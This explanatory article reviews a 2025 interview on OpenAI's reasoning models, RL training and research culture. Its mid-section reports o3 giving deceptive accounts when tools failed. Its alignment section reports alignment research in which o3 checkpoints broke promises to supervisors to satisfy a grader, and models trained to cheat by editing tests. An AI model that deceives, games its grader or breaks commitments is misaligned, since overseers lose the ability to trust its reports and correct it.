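# Jerry Tworek's October 2025 interview with Matt Turck on how OpenAI builds reasoning models

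## The interview and its account of how reasoning models think

"How GPT-5 Thinks" is a 76-minute interview with Jerry Tworek, at the time a vice president of research at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Matt Turck, a managing director of the venture capital firm FirstMark, recorded it for his MAD Podcast and published it on 16 October 2025, ten weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5. They first discuss what happens while ChatGPT shows that it is "thinking", then how OpenAI trains reasoning models, how the company organises its research, and whether the same methods could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most intellectual work.

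Tworek joined OpenAI in 2019, first worked on a robot hand that learned to solve a Rubik's Cube, and later led the work on o1. This was OpenAI's first reasoning model, meaning a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. He was already on the project when it was called Q*, and later Strawberry, according to Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026), a podcast interview he gave just after leaving the company. He grew up in Poland, studied mathematics in Warsaw, worked in derivatives trading at JPMorgan and co-founded a hedge fund before joining OpenAI.

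No full transcript of the Turck interview appears to be public, but there are two written records besides the recording. The publisher's description, The MAD Podcast's *How GPT-5 Thinks* (2025), is reliable but short, with a timed list of chapters and a summary of a few of Tworek's positions. Kowalski's *GPT-5 ≈ o3.1! OpenAI Details Thinking Mechanism* is much fuller and covers the conversation topic by topic. However, it is undated, reads like a translation (the host becomes "Matt Turk"), and mixes its writer's opinions with Tworek's. Its quotations may well have passed through a second language, so they are more useful for Tworek's arguments than for his exact wording. The two records agree on the history of the models, where they overlap.

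### What a reasoning model does

A language model is a program that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a short word or a piece of a word. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token across a very large collection of text, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right token more likely. Predicting such varied text well depends on grammar, facts and some arithmetic, so the model learns these too. To answer a question, it predicts one token, adds it to the text, and predicts the next.

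A model uses roughly the same amount of computation for each token, however difficult the question is, which is a problem for hard questions. Suppose someone asks for 47 × 36 and wants only the result. The model has to commit to the first digits before it has worked anything out in writing. A weak model might answer 1,592, which is about the right size but wrong. If it writes out the working instead, it can calculate that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, then add them to get 1,692. Each step is easy, and each result stays in the text for the next step to use.

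The written working is a chain of thought. It also gives the model more computation to work with, because every extra token is another pass through the model. Test-time compute is the name for the computation that a model spends while answering, as opposed to during training. (Any current model can multiply 47 by 36 without help. The same difficulty comes back with a long proof or a large program.)

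At first, people got chains of thought by asking for them. By Kowalski's account, Tworek recalled that a model might fail a question when asked directly but succeed when the prompt told it to go step by step. OpenAI trains reasoning models to do this unprompted through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives scores, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The models also learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the technical and safety document released with the model. Sequoia Capital's notes on an interview with o1's makers likewise list backtracking and self-correction as abilities that appeared once the model had more time, and that earlier language models mostly lacked. In the multiplication above, such a model could write 1,592, check it another way (50 × 36 − 3 × 36 = 1,800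 − 108 = 1,692), notice the mismatch and go back.

Tworek defined reasoning broadly, as the search for an answer one does not yet have, which may involve calculating, looking things up or learning something along the way. He compared it to human thought. The comparison describes the purpose of the process well enough, but it leaves open whether the written steps are a complete record of the computation that produced the answer.

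### How long to think

Tworek told Turck that a model's results tend to get better the longer it reasons. This was OpenAI's general view, and its chief operating officer had told Big Technology much the same when GPT-5 came out.

The most useful evidence on how much a model gains from thinking longer comes from Tworek's colleague Yann Dubois, who co-leads a team at OpenAI that works on the last stages of training. He came on the same podcast in May 2026, and thetranscriptdesk published an edited transcript, *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*. Dubois agreed that longer thinking helps, but said that the gains flatten out and that the curves look somewhat logarithmic, depending on the test. On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of computation adds the same amount. To use made-up numbers, if going from one minute to two adds three points to a test score, going to four minutes adds three more, and going to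 eight adds another three. A full hour is nearly six doublings, so it adds about 18 points. Dubois said he seldom uses OpenAI's slowest setting, "Pro", because he is impatient, but that mathematicians he knows leave it running for an hour or two.

OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-5 pro give some idea of how much the extra computation helps in practice. GPT-5 pro uses more test-time compute than the ordinary reasoning version and runs parts of the work in parallel. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), outside experts preferred its answers to the ordinary version's 67.8% of the time on more than 1,000 realistic prompts, and it made 22% fewer major errors.

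Tworek's rule needs two qualifications. First, it holds for a given model but is little help in comparing models, because better training can substitute for longer reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, when reasoning, outperformed its predecessor o3 while writing 50–80% fewer tokens. Second, Dubois pointed out that a model acting on its own has some chance of a mistake every few minutes, so a wrong final result becomes more likely the longer it runs. If each step carries a 1% chance of an error that the model never catches, a hundred-step task finishes without such an error only 37% of the time. This is consistent with Tworek's rule, because more thought about a step makes an error in that step less likely, even though a longer task has more steps where errors can occur.

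Most users dislike waiting for an answer, Tworek said, and OpenAI had learned this from their feedback. The company therefore let users choose between models with high and low reasoning, and was experimenting with heuristics (rules of thumb) to balance reasoning against waiting time automatically. According to Kowalski, Tworek also said that models in internal tests could think for half an hour, an hour or longer, and that the obstacle to offering this was product design.

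That description is simpler than the events of the previous two months. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 with a router, a component that sends each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, so that users would not have to choose. The router considered the question's difficulty and type, the tools it might need, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". It kept learning from users' behaviour, including when they switched models by hand. Within weeks OpenAI had added manual "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes (The Decoder, *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*). In September, after complaints that the reasoning model took too long, it let paying users adjust how long the model thinks (BGR's *GPT-5's Thinking Speed Update Lets You Decide How Long ChatGPT Should Reason* quotes the announcement).

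The router did not last long for most people. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported from the release notes that on 11 December 2025 OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. OpenAI said that these users preferred the standard chat experience. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, an unnamed source told *Wired* that the router had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning models can take minutes to reply. Gizmodo emphasized that reasoning also costs OpenAI more to run. No public evidence shows how much each motive mattered, but Tworek was right about users' impatience, which was clearly part of the reason.

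Later models moved more of the decision into training. With GPT-5.1, in November 2025, OpenAI changed the training so that the model thinks less about easy questions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025) gives the example of a request for a routine programming command, which took GPT-5 about 250 tokens and ten seconds and GPT-5.1 about 50 tokens and two seconds. Developers could also set the effort, from "none" (the default) to "high". TestingCatalog reported that in ChatGPT even the fast version, GPT-5.1 Instant, began to decide when a question needed longer thought. Dubois said that part of his team's job was deciding how much a model should think about each problem.

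Manual control remained, however. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for a flagship model of late 2026, lists five effort levels from "low" to "max", and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* explains how developers can change the level during a conversation. ChatGPT users were still choosing a model and a reasoning effort in September 2026, according to release notes from OpenAI (2026). A year after the interview, the arrangement was much as Tworek had described it, with better heuristics.

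### From o1 to "o3.1"

Tworek said that o1, the model he had led, was good mainly at puzzles, and he regarded it as more a demonstration of a technique than a useful product. For him, the real shift came with o3, which could use tools, draw on information from several sources, and keep working until it had an answer. He came to trust reasoning models fully only with o3. He called GPT-5 roughly "o3.1" and said OpenAI next wanted another jump as large as the one to o3.

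The verdict on o1 is plausible. Dubois explained that OpenAI had optimised its early reasoning models mostly for problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming contests, so one would expect o1 to be good at puzzles.

Dubois's account fits less well with Tworek's praise of o3, because Dubois put o3 in the same early group. He said OpenAI's staff could first hand the models a significant part of their work in about December 2025, two months after Tworek's interview. Some of this is surely promotion, since Dubois was there to talk about the newly released GPT-5.5. Tworek also had a new model to promote but credited the older one, which makes his testimony a little more persuasive. The two men may also have had different thresholds in mind, because a researcher can trust a model's answers to his own questions well before a company can rely on it for a day's work.

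OpenAI's tests involving tool use and persistence, the two qualities Tworek singled out, give another reason to be cautious about trusting o3. When testers deliberately broke the model's web-browsing tool, 61% of o3's responses were deceptive by OpenAI's measure, meaning they misrepresented its reasoning or actions, compared with 11% for GPT-5's reasoning model. When testers removed the images from questions about images, o3 still answered confidently 87% of the time, while GPT-5's reasoning model did so 9% of the time. A model that learns to keep going until it has an answer may produce one when none is available. However, OpenAI built these tests around known weak spots. On conversations typical of ordinary ChatGPT use, it put the rate of deception at 4.8% for o3 and 2.1% for GPT-5. Tworek's trust in o3 was reasonable for everyday questions but risky for tasks where a tool might fail silently.

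The "o3.1" label doesn't fit GPT-5 neatly, because GPT-5 was several models. The GPT-5 system card suggests thinking of each as the successor to an earlier model.

| Earlier model | GPT-5 successor | Type of successor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | fast |
| GPT-4o-mini | gpt-5-main-mini | fast |
| o3 | gpt-5-thinking | reasoning |
| o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | reasoning |
| GPT-4.1-nano | gpt-5-thinking-nano | reasoning |
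| o3 Pro | gpt-5-thinking-pro | reasoning, with parallel test-time compute |

Tworek's label fits gpt-5-thinking and its close relatives, but not gpt-5-main, which answered most questions and replaced GPT-4o, a model outside the o-series. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said soon after the launch that the router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, figures that The Decoder repeats. So for the large majority of users, GPT-5 was closer to a "4o.1". The table shows each model's place in OpenAI's range, but not whether OpenAI built gpt-5-thinking from o3 or trained it from scratch.

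The step from o3 to GPT-5 was as small as ".1" implies on plain recall of facts, but much bigger on reliability. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% correctly without web access, and o3 54%. In a sample of real ChatGPT conversations with browsing switched on, gpt-5-thinking had 78% fewer responses with a major factual error than o3. Given that and the lower token use, ".1" seems to understate the change, though as a description of the method it is still more accurate than the "significant leap in intelligence" in OpenAI's announcement. Tworek had described GPT-5 in similar terms before the launch. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI says GPT-5 is about doing everything better with "less model switching"*, he said that it was meant to improve what existing models could already do, "with less model switching".

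The label has become more accurate in one respect. OpenAI said at the launch that it planned to merge the fast and reasoning models into one, and in 2026 an update to GPT-5.6 Sol combined ChatGPT's Instant and Thinking modes, according to 9to5Mac. GPT-6 Astra has no setting that turns reasoning off. By then, OpenAI's entire flagship was a reasoning model, whereas only part of GPT-5 was in October 2025.

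### How people received the episode

Apart from forum posts, Kowalski's article is the only detailed written response to the interview to have surfaced. Its headline uses the "o3.1" remark, which Kowalski read as a sign of incremental scaling. The article advised developers to expect longer waits on tasks that need deeper reasoning. Kowalski's reading of the remark is a fair inference, but the advice is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own figures, in which GPT-5 did better than o3 with far fewer tokens. Kowalski also mentions that people on social media joked about an OpenAI vice president paying $200 a month for ChatGPT.

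Tworek promoted the episode himself, recommending it to anyone who wanted to go deep into reinforcement learning, which takes up much of the interview's second half.

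## How pre-training and reinforcement learning are combined

Tworek described today's language models as the product of pre-training followed by reinforcement learning (RL). According to Kowalski, Tworek said OpenAI's research had centred on this combination since 2019 and that neither stage could succeed without the other.

Tworek compared RL to training a dog, where the owner gives the dog a treat or a smile when it behaves well and shows displeasure when it misbehaves. In RL, the treat is the reward, a numerical score for what the system did. The policy is the system's way of behaving, which he defined as a mathematical function from observations to actions. The environment is everything the policy perceives and can affect, and it responds to the policy's actions. His example was learning the guitar, where the player plucks a string and can tell from the sound how well it went.

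For a language model, the observation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. If the model can run programs or search the web, the results become part of its next observation. The reward often comes only after the answer is complete. Training then makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely.

The comparison with the dog is weak here because a dog wants the treat before its training starts, whereas a model receives nothing and can learn behaviour that earns high reward without representing the reward. Researchers don't yet know whether RL still produces models that act as if they were seeking reward, and the answer matters for Tworek's view of alignment.

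### GPT-4 and human feedback

Tworek used GPT-4 as an example of what RL adds. He recalled that OpenAI's staff were disappointed soon after first training it, because its longer answers lost coherence. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fixed the problem. In RLHF, people compare answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and RL then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This probably helped because people judge whole answers when they compare them, whereas pre-training scores one token at a time and never directly rewards coherence across a long answer.

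RLHF seems to have made GPT-4 easier to use without adding much to its knowledge. In OpenAI's 2023 technical report, GPT-4 scored 73.7% on multiple-choice exam questions before RLHF and 74.0% after. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 with a model from the GPT-3.5 family, which OpenAI had also trained with RLHF. GPT-4 followed in March 2023, so the dates don't fit Kowalski's claim that adding RLHF to GPT-4 produced the "ChatGPT moment".

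Many researchers doubted at the time that RL was worth the trouble. Dubois, who was not yet at OpenAI, said in the interview transcribed by thetranscriptdesk that he had thought it an overcomplicated way to get ChatGPT's results. He and his colleagues at Stanford built a model called Alpaca to reproduce those results with supervised fine-tuning alone, in which a model imitates example answers, in this case about 50,000 of them.

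Dubois has since changed his mind, and he gave two reasons why imitation falls short. A model that copies people's answers will not surpass the people it copies. Imitation can also teach a model to make things up. Suppose a person's example answer cites a research paper that the model has never come across. Training on that answer teaches the model to produce citations whether or not it knows of any. In RL the model writes its own answers, and a citation that it invents will almost always be wrong and score badly. (Dubois credited this argument to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI.)

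### GRPO, and why reinforcement learning needs a head start

In mathematics and programming, a procedure that checks whether an answer is right, called a verifier, can replace people's opinions. It can, for instance, compare the answer with a known solution or run a program against tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek built a simple RL method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), around rewards from verifiers. It introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* in 2024 and used it for the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* in 2025.

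With GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the verifier gives each one a reward. The training procedure then calculates an "advantage" for each answer:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model writes eight answers, of which two are right (reward 1) and six are wrong (reward 0). The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one were right, it would get about +2.65, because a success counts for more when it is rare. PPO, the older standard method, usually trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean instead, which saves memory and computation.

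If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. This is the clearest argument for Tworek's view that RL needs pre-training. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries, only about 0.08% of groups of eight contain a right answer. If it succeeds once in ten tries, 57% do. Pre-training, often followed by some imitation, has to raise the model's success rate from the first level to something like the second. Dubois made the same point, saying that RL from scratch is very inefficient because the model has to stumble on the right answer. The model also learns nothing from questions it always gets right, so a lab needs harder ones as the model improves.

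The other half of Tworek's claim, that pre-training needs RL, holds less strictly, since Alpaca followed instructions reasonably well without RL. The claim is more convincing for models that have to check their own work or carry out long tasks, where good examples to imitate are scarce.

Tworek praised DeepSeek for publishing GRPO, saying that it let many US labs without advanced RL programmes start training reasoning models sooner. Kowalski does not name the labs, so the claim is hard to check, but Dubois later made it more plausible by saying that open-source developers had largely converged on GRPO. He would not say what OpenAI used.

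Josh McGrath, who works on OpenAI's thinking models, gave a slightly different explanation of its importance in Latent Space's *[State of Post-Training] From GPT-4.1 to 5.1* (2025), a podcast interview from that December. When he first read about GRPO, he thought it was a neat method that was a bit cheaper. He came to think that the reward mattered more than the formula, because people disagree much less about whether a mathematical answer is right than about which answer they prefer. If he is right, other labs learned from DeepSeek what to reward as well as how to train.

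### Why it is harder to scale

Tworek said that RL is delicate and has more bottlenecks and ways to fail than pre-training. He compared the two to making semiconductors and making steel. Kowalski's sentence about this is muddled, but RL seems to correspond to making semiconductors.

McGrath, who worked on pre-training data before moving to RL, said that in pre-training, engineers send tokens to many machines, get back basically one number, and use it to adjust the model. An RL run contains many tasks, each of which may have its own grading method and therefore its own infrastructure. He described watching a run at 12:30 a.m., noticing that something looked wrong, and having to quickly understand a colleague's unfamiliar code. He wouldn't say whether RL had ten times as many moving parts.

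Dubois added two difficulties that better engineering would not remove. RL requires a model to write huge numbers of answers, which takes a lot of compute, and it is hard to tell which part of an answer deserves the credit. In the GRPO example, every token in a right answer gets the same +1.73, including any wrong turn that the model later corrected. This may not matter much in a short calculation, but if a model works through 100,000 tokens and then gets a single pass or fail, the result contains very little information about which steps helped. Pre-training on the same amount of text would provide a correct next token to learn from at every position. Dubois called the difficulty of assigning credit a major hurdle for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves.

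Labs accept the difficulty because the gains can be large. McGrath said he switched jobs because he would rather change a model's behaviour by 40% than make pre-training 3% more efficient.

### Beyond mathematics and code

Tworek thought RL could work in any field where someone can evaluate the results and calculate a feedback signal, even if answers are not simply right or wrong. Taken literally, this is nearly a truism, since RL needs a reward and a reward is an evaluation. It doesn't settle the harder question of how good the evaluation has to be.

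McGrath answered that rewards lie on a spectrum of trustworthiness. He pointed out that RLHF and RL with verifiers use the same family of methods and differ mainly in where the reward comes from. He found it odd to call human preferences "unverifiable", since a reward model checks an answer against a prediction of what people will like. For any reward, he wanted to know what would happen after a lot of optimisation against it. A small flaw in a reward does little harm when training is light, but heavy training gives the model many more chances to find answers that exploit the flaw.

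By May 2026 OpenAI had moved well along in the direction Tworek described. Dubois said the company had applied the tools it built for checkable problems to messier work, and he saw nothing special about mathematics or code that would stop other fields from following. In the same interview, Turck quoted OpenAI's figures for the newly released GPT-5.5, which scored 88.5% on internal investment-banking modelling tasks but 51.1% on a test called Office QA Pro.

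The difficulty of evaluating models was still slowing progress in some fields. Cybersecurity had advanced quickly, Dubois said, because one can immediately test whether a reported vulnerability is real. Websites are harder to evaluate because there is no single best version to compare them with. OpenAI's researchers use its coding models every day, but they know too little about law to see what needs fixing there. As models improve, fewer people can judge their work in specialised fields, so Dubois's team puts much of its effort into using models as judges.

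So Tworek was largely right about where RL could be applied, but his condition that someone can evaluate the results is hard to meet, and it gets harder as the work becomes more valuable. Using a model as the judge makes grading cheaper, but its scores are another imperfect reward that the model being trained can exploit.

### Alignment as a reinforcement learning problem

Alignment means getting a model to act as people intend. Tworek told Turck that it is essentially an RL problem, and that a model has to understand its actions and their consequences deeply to choose well. He also thought the work would never end, because what people want from AI changes as civilisation does.

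There is a good case for this view. People can often recognise good conduct without being able to write out an example for every situation, and RL only requires them to recognise it. RLHF had already made models much more useful in this way. Newer evidence also suggests that good behaviour learned through RL can generalise. In 2026, Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI used RL to train a model on realistic scenarios that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility (accepting correction), and the model improved on several alignment tests.

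Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment outside OpenAI, using 100 steps of GRPO on the open model GPT-OSS-20B. The model's behaviour improved in fields the training had not covered, and it was better at resisting prompts that pushed it towards a bad persona. They got much weaker results on other models. They suspected that their artificial training data was not good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve.

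The main objection to Tworek's view concerns the dog analogy. A dog that sits because it wants a biscuit may stop sitting when nobody has one. Similarly, RL may teach a model to seek high scores from its grader, the process that scores its answers, when the developers wanted it to be honest or helpful. As long as the grader rewards honesty, a model that seeks high scores and one that aims to be honest will both behave honestly, so developers cannot tell them apart by their scores.

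*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell whether a model follows its grader's preferences or another party's when the two conflict. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, generated thousands of fake memos, articles and papers about what different parties wanted. In one set, for example, OpenAI's grader rewards code with single quotation marks while OpenAI's leadership wants double ones. They trained one copy of a model on this set and another on a set with the preferences reversed, then gave both copies the same coding tasks. If each copy follows the preference its training set attributed to the grader, the model is following the grader over the leadership.

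They used training documents because a model that reads about a grader in its prompt may suspect it is being tested. They always included two parties with opposing preferences because a model that learns only what the grader likes might assume that users like it too.

The team applied this to four saved versions of o3 from different points in a single RL run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The versions' behavior changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

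A further experiment tested honesty instead of the use of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and the leadership demanded honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership demanded finishing the task at all costs. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

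| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the RL run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the RL run | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two conditions grew from 16 points to 78. The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any of the documents, so the 9% is more striking. Learning that the grader valued honesty was enough for the model to keep its promise nearly every time, even though the leadership now supposedly wanted the task finished. RL had made the model very responsive to what it believed would be rewarded, and much of its honesty depended on that belief.

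*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, gives a simpler example. When a late version of the model was asked for a random odd number and also given a stray block of data showing that a grader rewarded even numbers, it answered 4.

Højmark and colleagues also tried their method on models whose tendencies they had some reason to know. Redwood Research, another safety group, had used RL to train a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that cheated on coding tasks by editing the tests. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the ordinary model and 86 for the cheating one. Redwood had trained a version of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 in the same way, but its gap rose only from 2 points to 15, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned the cheating less thoroughly.

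The o3 result comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the method worked reliably only after extensive revisions to its documents. The result also doesn't cover the o3 that the public used, which had been through safety training. But safety training may not solve the problem, because if a model follows its grader, punishing it for a lie may teach it only that this grader punishes this kind of lie.

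More varied training may not solve it either. *Physics of RL*, an essay built around a simple mathematical model, hypothesizes that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, reward-seeking comes to dominate with enough variety, even if it starts out very rare. If a lab with enough computation for 100 rounds of training uses them all on one kind of task, a trick that works only there can earn a reward 100 times. If it uses one round on each of 100 kinds of task, the trick can earn a reward only once, but working out what the grader rewards can succeed every time. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduced a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during RL, so that researchers can test such arguments quantitatively.

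The o3 results fit the essay's hypothesis but do not test it, because Højmark and colleagues followed one run and did not compare varied training with narrow training. If the hypothesis is right, it is a problem for OpenAI, because extending RL from mathematics and code to the rest of the economy makes the training more varied.

Tworek's claim is therefore about half right. RL is a powerful way to change how a model behaves and also one source of the problem, so anyone working on alignment has to understand it. But a high reward cannot show why a model behaved well. To find out, researchers need evidence other than the reward, such as Højmark and colleagues' conflicting documents or monitors that read a model's internal activity. Anthropic used such a monitor on Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, a result Højmark and colleagues cite.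 Tworek's condition that a model should understand the consequences of its actions doesn't solve this, because a model that understands its situation better is also better at working out what its grader will reward. He was probably right that the work will never be finished, though changing human values are only part of the reason.

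## Research at OpenAI as he described it, and why he left

Training reasoning models takes a lot of computing power and many people's work, so OpenAI has to choose which ideas to back. Tworek told Turck that the company combines direction from the top with freedom further down. According to Kowalski, it concentrates its people and resources on three or four main projects, and the researchers on each have considerable say in what they try. Tworek spent much of his time talking to other researchers and helping them improve their plans.

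This freedom can lead to good results, as it did in programming contests. In 2025 an OpenAI system did unexpectedly well at the ICPC World Finals, the top contest for university teams. Tworek said the result was largely a by-product, because researchers had long used programming puzzles to test their ideas about RL.

In *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), a Core Memory podcast interview from that December, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that he and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, rank about 300 projects in a spreadsheet every month or two. The ranking guides how they share out computing power, and Chen said that people try all sorts of backroom deals to get more of it. His figure is compatible with Tworek's three or four projects, since many of the 300 are probably small experiments that serve a main project.

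Chen counted differently again in *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (June 2026). He described three research organisations, for pre-training, RL, and alignment and post-training, with perhaps three to five main bets each. That makes nine to fifteen main bets, more than Tworek's number, but the principle is the same. Managers also get some computing power to use as they like.

### Openness and speed

Tworek said that OpenAI's research department had about 600 people and that all of them knew what was happening on every project. OpenAI accepts a greater risk of leaks because it believes that bad decisions by ill-informed researchers do more harm. For example, if one team spends a month finding out that a new way of scoring answers makes training unstable, a second team that isn't told may repeat the work.

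Tworek can't have meant literally that everyone knows everything, because Chen has to set time aside to understand 300 projects as part of his job. But it matters a lot whether researchers can find out about a colleague's work when they need to. Chen, who was also a trader before he joined OpenAI, recalled that traders tended to hide their discoveries, sometimes even from colleagues, because their value depended on what they knew.

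Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI has struck the right balance, but the risk of sharing research widely inside the company was growing. A researcher who knows about every project can take much more to a rival than one who knows only his own. Chen said Meta had tried to recruit half of his direct reports, though they all declined.

Tworek credited OpenAI's fast progress from o1 to GPT-5, in about a year, to its organisation, its momentum and the productivity of its staff. He added that they believed the work was important, because AI would be built and deployed only once in history, and that they used OpenAI's own tools, such as its coding tool Codex. Executives at many successful companies could give most of these reasons, so the small number of main projects is a more informative explanation. It lets OpenAI put many people behind a method soon after it starts to work, but it leaves less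 support for people whose ideas fall outside those projects.

### The dispute behind his departure

On 5 January 2026, less than twelve weeks after the interview came out, Tworek announced that he was leaving. He said he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI", as quoted in *OpenAI reasoning chief Jerry Tworek quits after 7 years* (Panda, 2026). The Decoder, in *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*, took this as a dig at Sam Altman's focus on products and revenue.

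A Financial Times report, also published in The Irish Times as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), gave a more specific reason for his departure. It drew on ten current and former employees. Tworek wanted to work on continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from experience after deployment. People close to him said OpenAI's leaders rejected his requests for more staff and computing power, which led to a stand-off with Pachocki. Others who knew about the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's particular scientific approach and thought the existing language-model architecture was more promising.

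Several people told the newspaper that in recent months OpenAI had often refused computing power to researchers who did not work on language models, or had given them too little to test their ideas. One former senior employee recalled feeling like a "second-class citizen" compared with people on the main projects. Those working on the image and video generators DALL-E and Sora also felt neglected. OpenAI later cut Sora, a decision Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, discussed in Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI*.

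Chen rejected this account. He told the newspaper that long-term, foundational research still received most of OpenAI's computing power and investment, and that hundreds of projects had started from researchers' own ideas. On Tworek's departure, TechBriefly's *OpenAI loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid ChatGPT pivot* (2026) quotes Chen only as saying he was "very excited" about the company's plans for 2026 and its work towards an automated scientist.

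Chen and the unhappy employees could both be right. In December, Chen had said that OpenAI used more computing power for exploration than for training the models themselves. Experiments on better ways to train a language model would count as exploration, but the employees' complaint was about research into replacing language models with something else. There appears to be no public breakdown showing how much computing power OpenAI used for that research.

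The other two departures in the report may point to serious problems, but neither person left for lack of computing power, as far as the report shows. Andrea Vallone, who led research on how ChatGPT should behave, reportedly had the "impossible" job of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to it. Tom Cunningham, an economist, suggested that OpenAI was moving away from impartial economic research towards work that promoted the company.

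Pachocki gave his view in April 2026, in an interview published as The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. When the host mentioned people who had left OpenAI to pursue continual learning, he replied that the company was already working towards it with its existing methods. He also said that OpenAI reserves a large share of its computing power for the methods it thinks will scale best, even when some of that share could speed up many smaller projects. He explained that otherwise it is easy to do a little of everything and fail at what matters most.

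OpenAI's history gives some support to both men. Chen recalled that when the company first considered investing heavily in reasoning, people asked why they should change a machine that was already working. He credited Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, with the conviction to pursue it. Tworek, who had led the work on o1, therefore had good reason to think an unpopular idea could succeed at OpenAI. But reasoning had powerful supporters, and this time Pachocki disagreed with him. This means a risky project at OpenAI depends heavily on the judgment of a few people, though Pachocki may have been right, since most unpopular research ideas presumably fail.

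### What he told Core Memory

Tworek explained his departure at greater length in the Core Memory interview, released on 22 January. Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek* (2026), a detailed summary, presents the departure as more a gradual parting than a quarrel. He recalled that OpenAI had about 30 people when he joined, so he could talk to everyone and move between research topics. As the company grew to thousands of people, the work became more specialised.

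He complained that OpenAI's team structure had begun to determine what research it did. Each team had its own responsibilities, which made it hard to work on anything that crossed them. Continual learning is a plausible example, because a model that learns from use might require changes to pre-training, RL and the product at the same time, which a team responsible for only one of these could not make alone.

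The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* adds that, in his view, risky fundamental research was no longer possible at a company that put measures such as user growth first. He thought the race to have the best model made every lab more cautious, as did high pay, because researchers with so much to lose chose projects likely to produce quick results.

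Pachocki disagreed with Tworek about the influence of users. He said that most of OpenAI's research had been about future technology and had become increasingly separate from its short-term product strategy. He also said that researchers normally try not to worry too much about a model's immediate quality, but that this was changing because better models now speed up research. So he accepted that short-term results had become more important, but for a different reason than Tworek's.

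Tworek was sad that all the large labs, not only OpenAI, were improving the same kind of model, the transformer, with similar methods, and that people with different ideas had almost nowhere to go. He thought the industry had almost stopped exploring. He compared this to RL, where a system can explore by trying something uncertain or exploit what has already worked. If it only exploits, it may never find a better option.

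This worry is persuasive for the industry as a whole, even if each lab's choice is reasonable. A lab that spends a year on a new architecture may fall behind its rivals, and if it succeeds, others could copy it and get most of the benefit. His supporting claim that almost no users could tell the leading models apart is weaker. Two models can answer everyday questions similarly and still differ a lot on hard work, and Tworek himself praised Anthropic's achievements in coding.

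He also thought that Google had caught up because OpenAI, despite its head start, made mistakes and moved too slowly. He gave few specifics and acknowledged that Google had made good decisions too. Chen's December interview offers some indirect support, because he said that OpenAI had spent the previous half-year strengthening its pre-training and building up a team for it, which suggests that it had fallen somewhat behind. But Chen was confident that OpenAI already had unreleased models as good as Google's Gemini 3. That month, Altman declared a "code red" over the need to improve ChatGPT.

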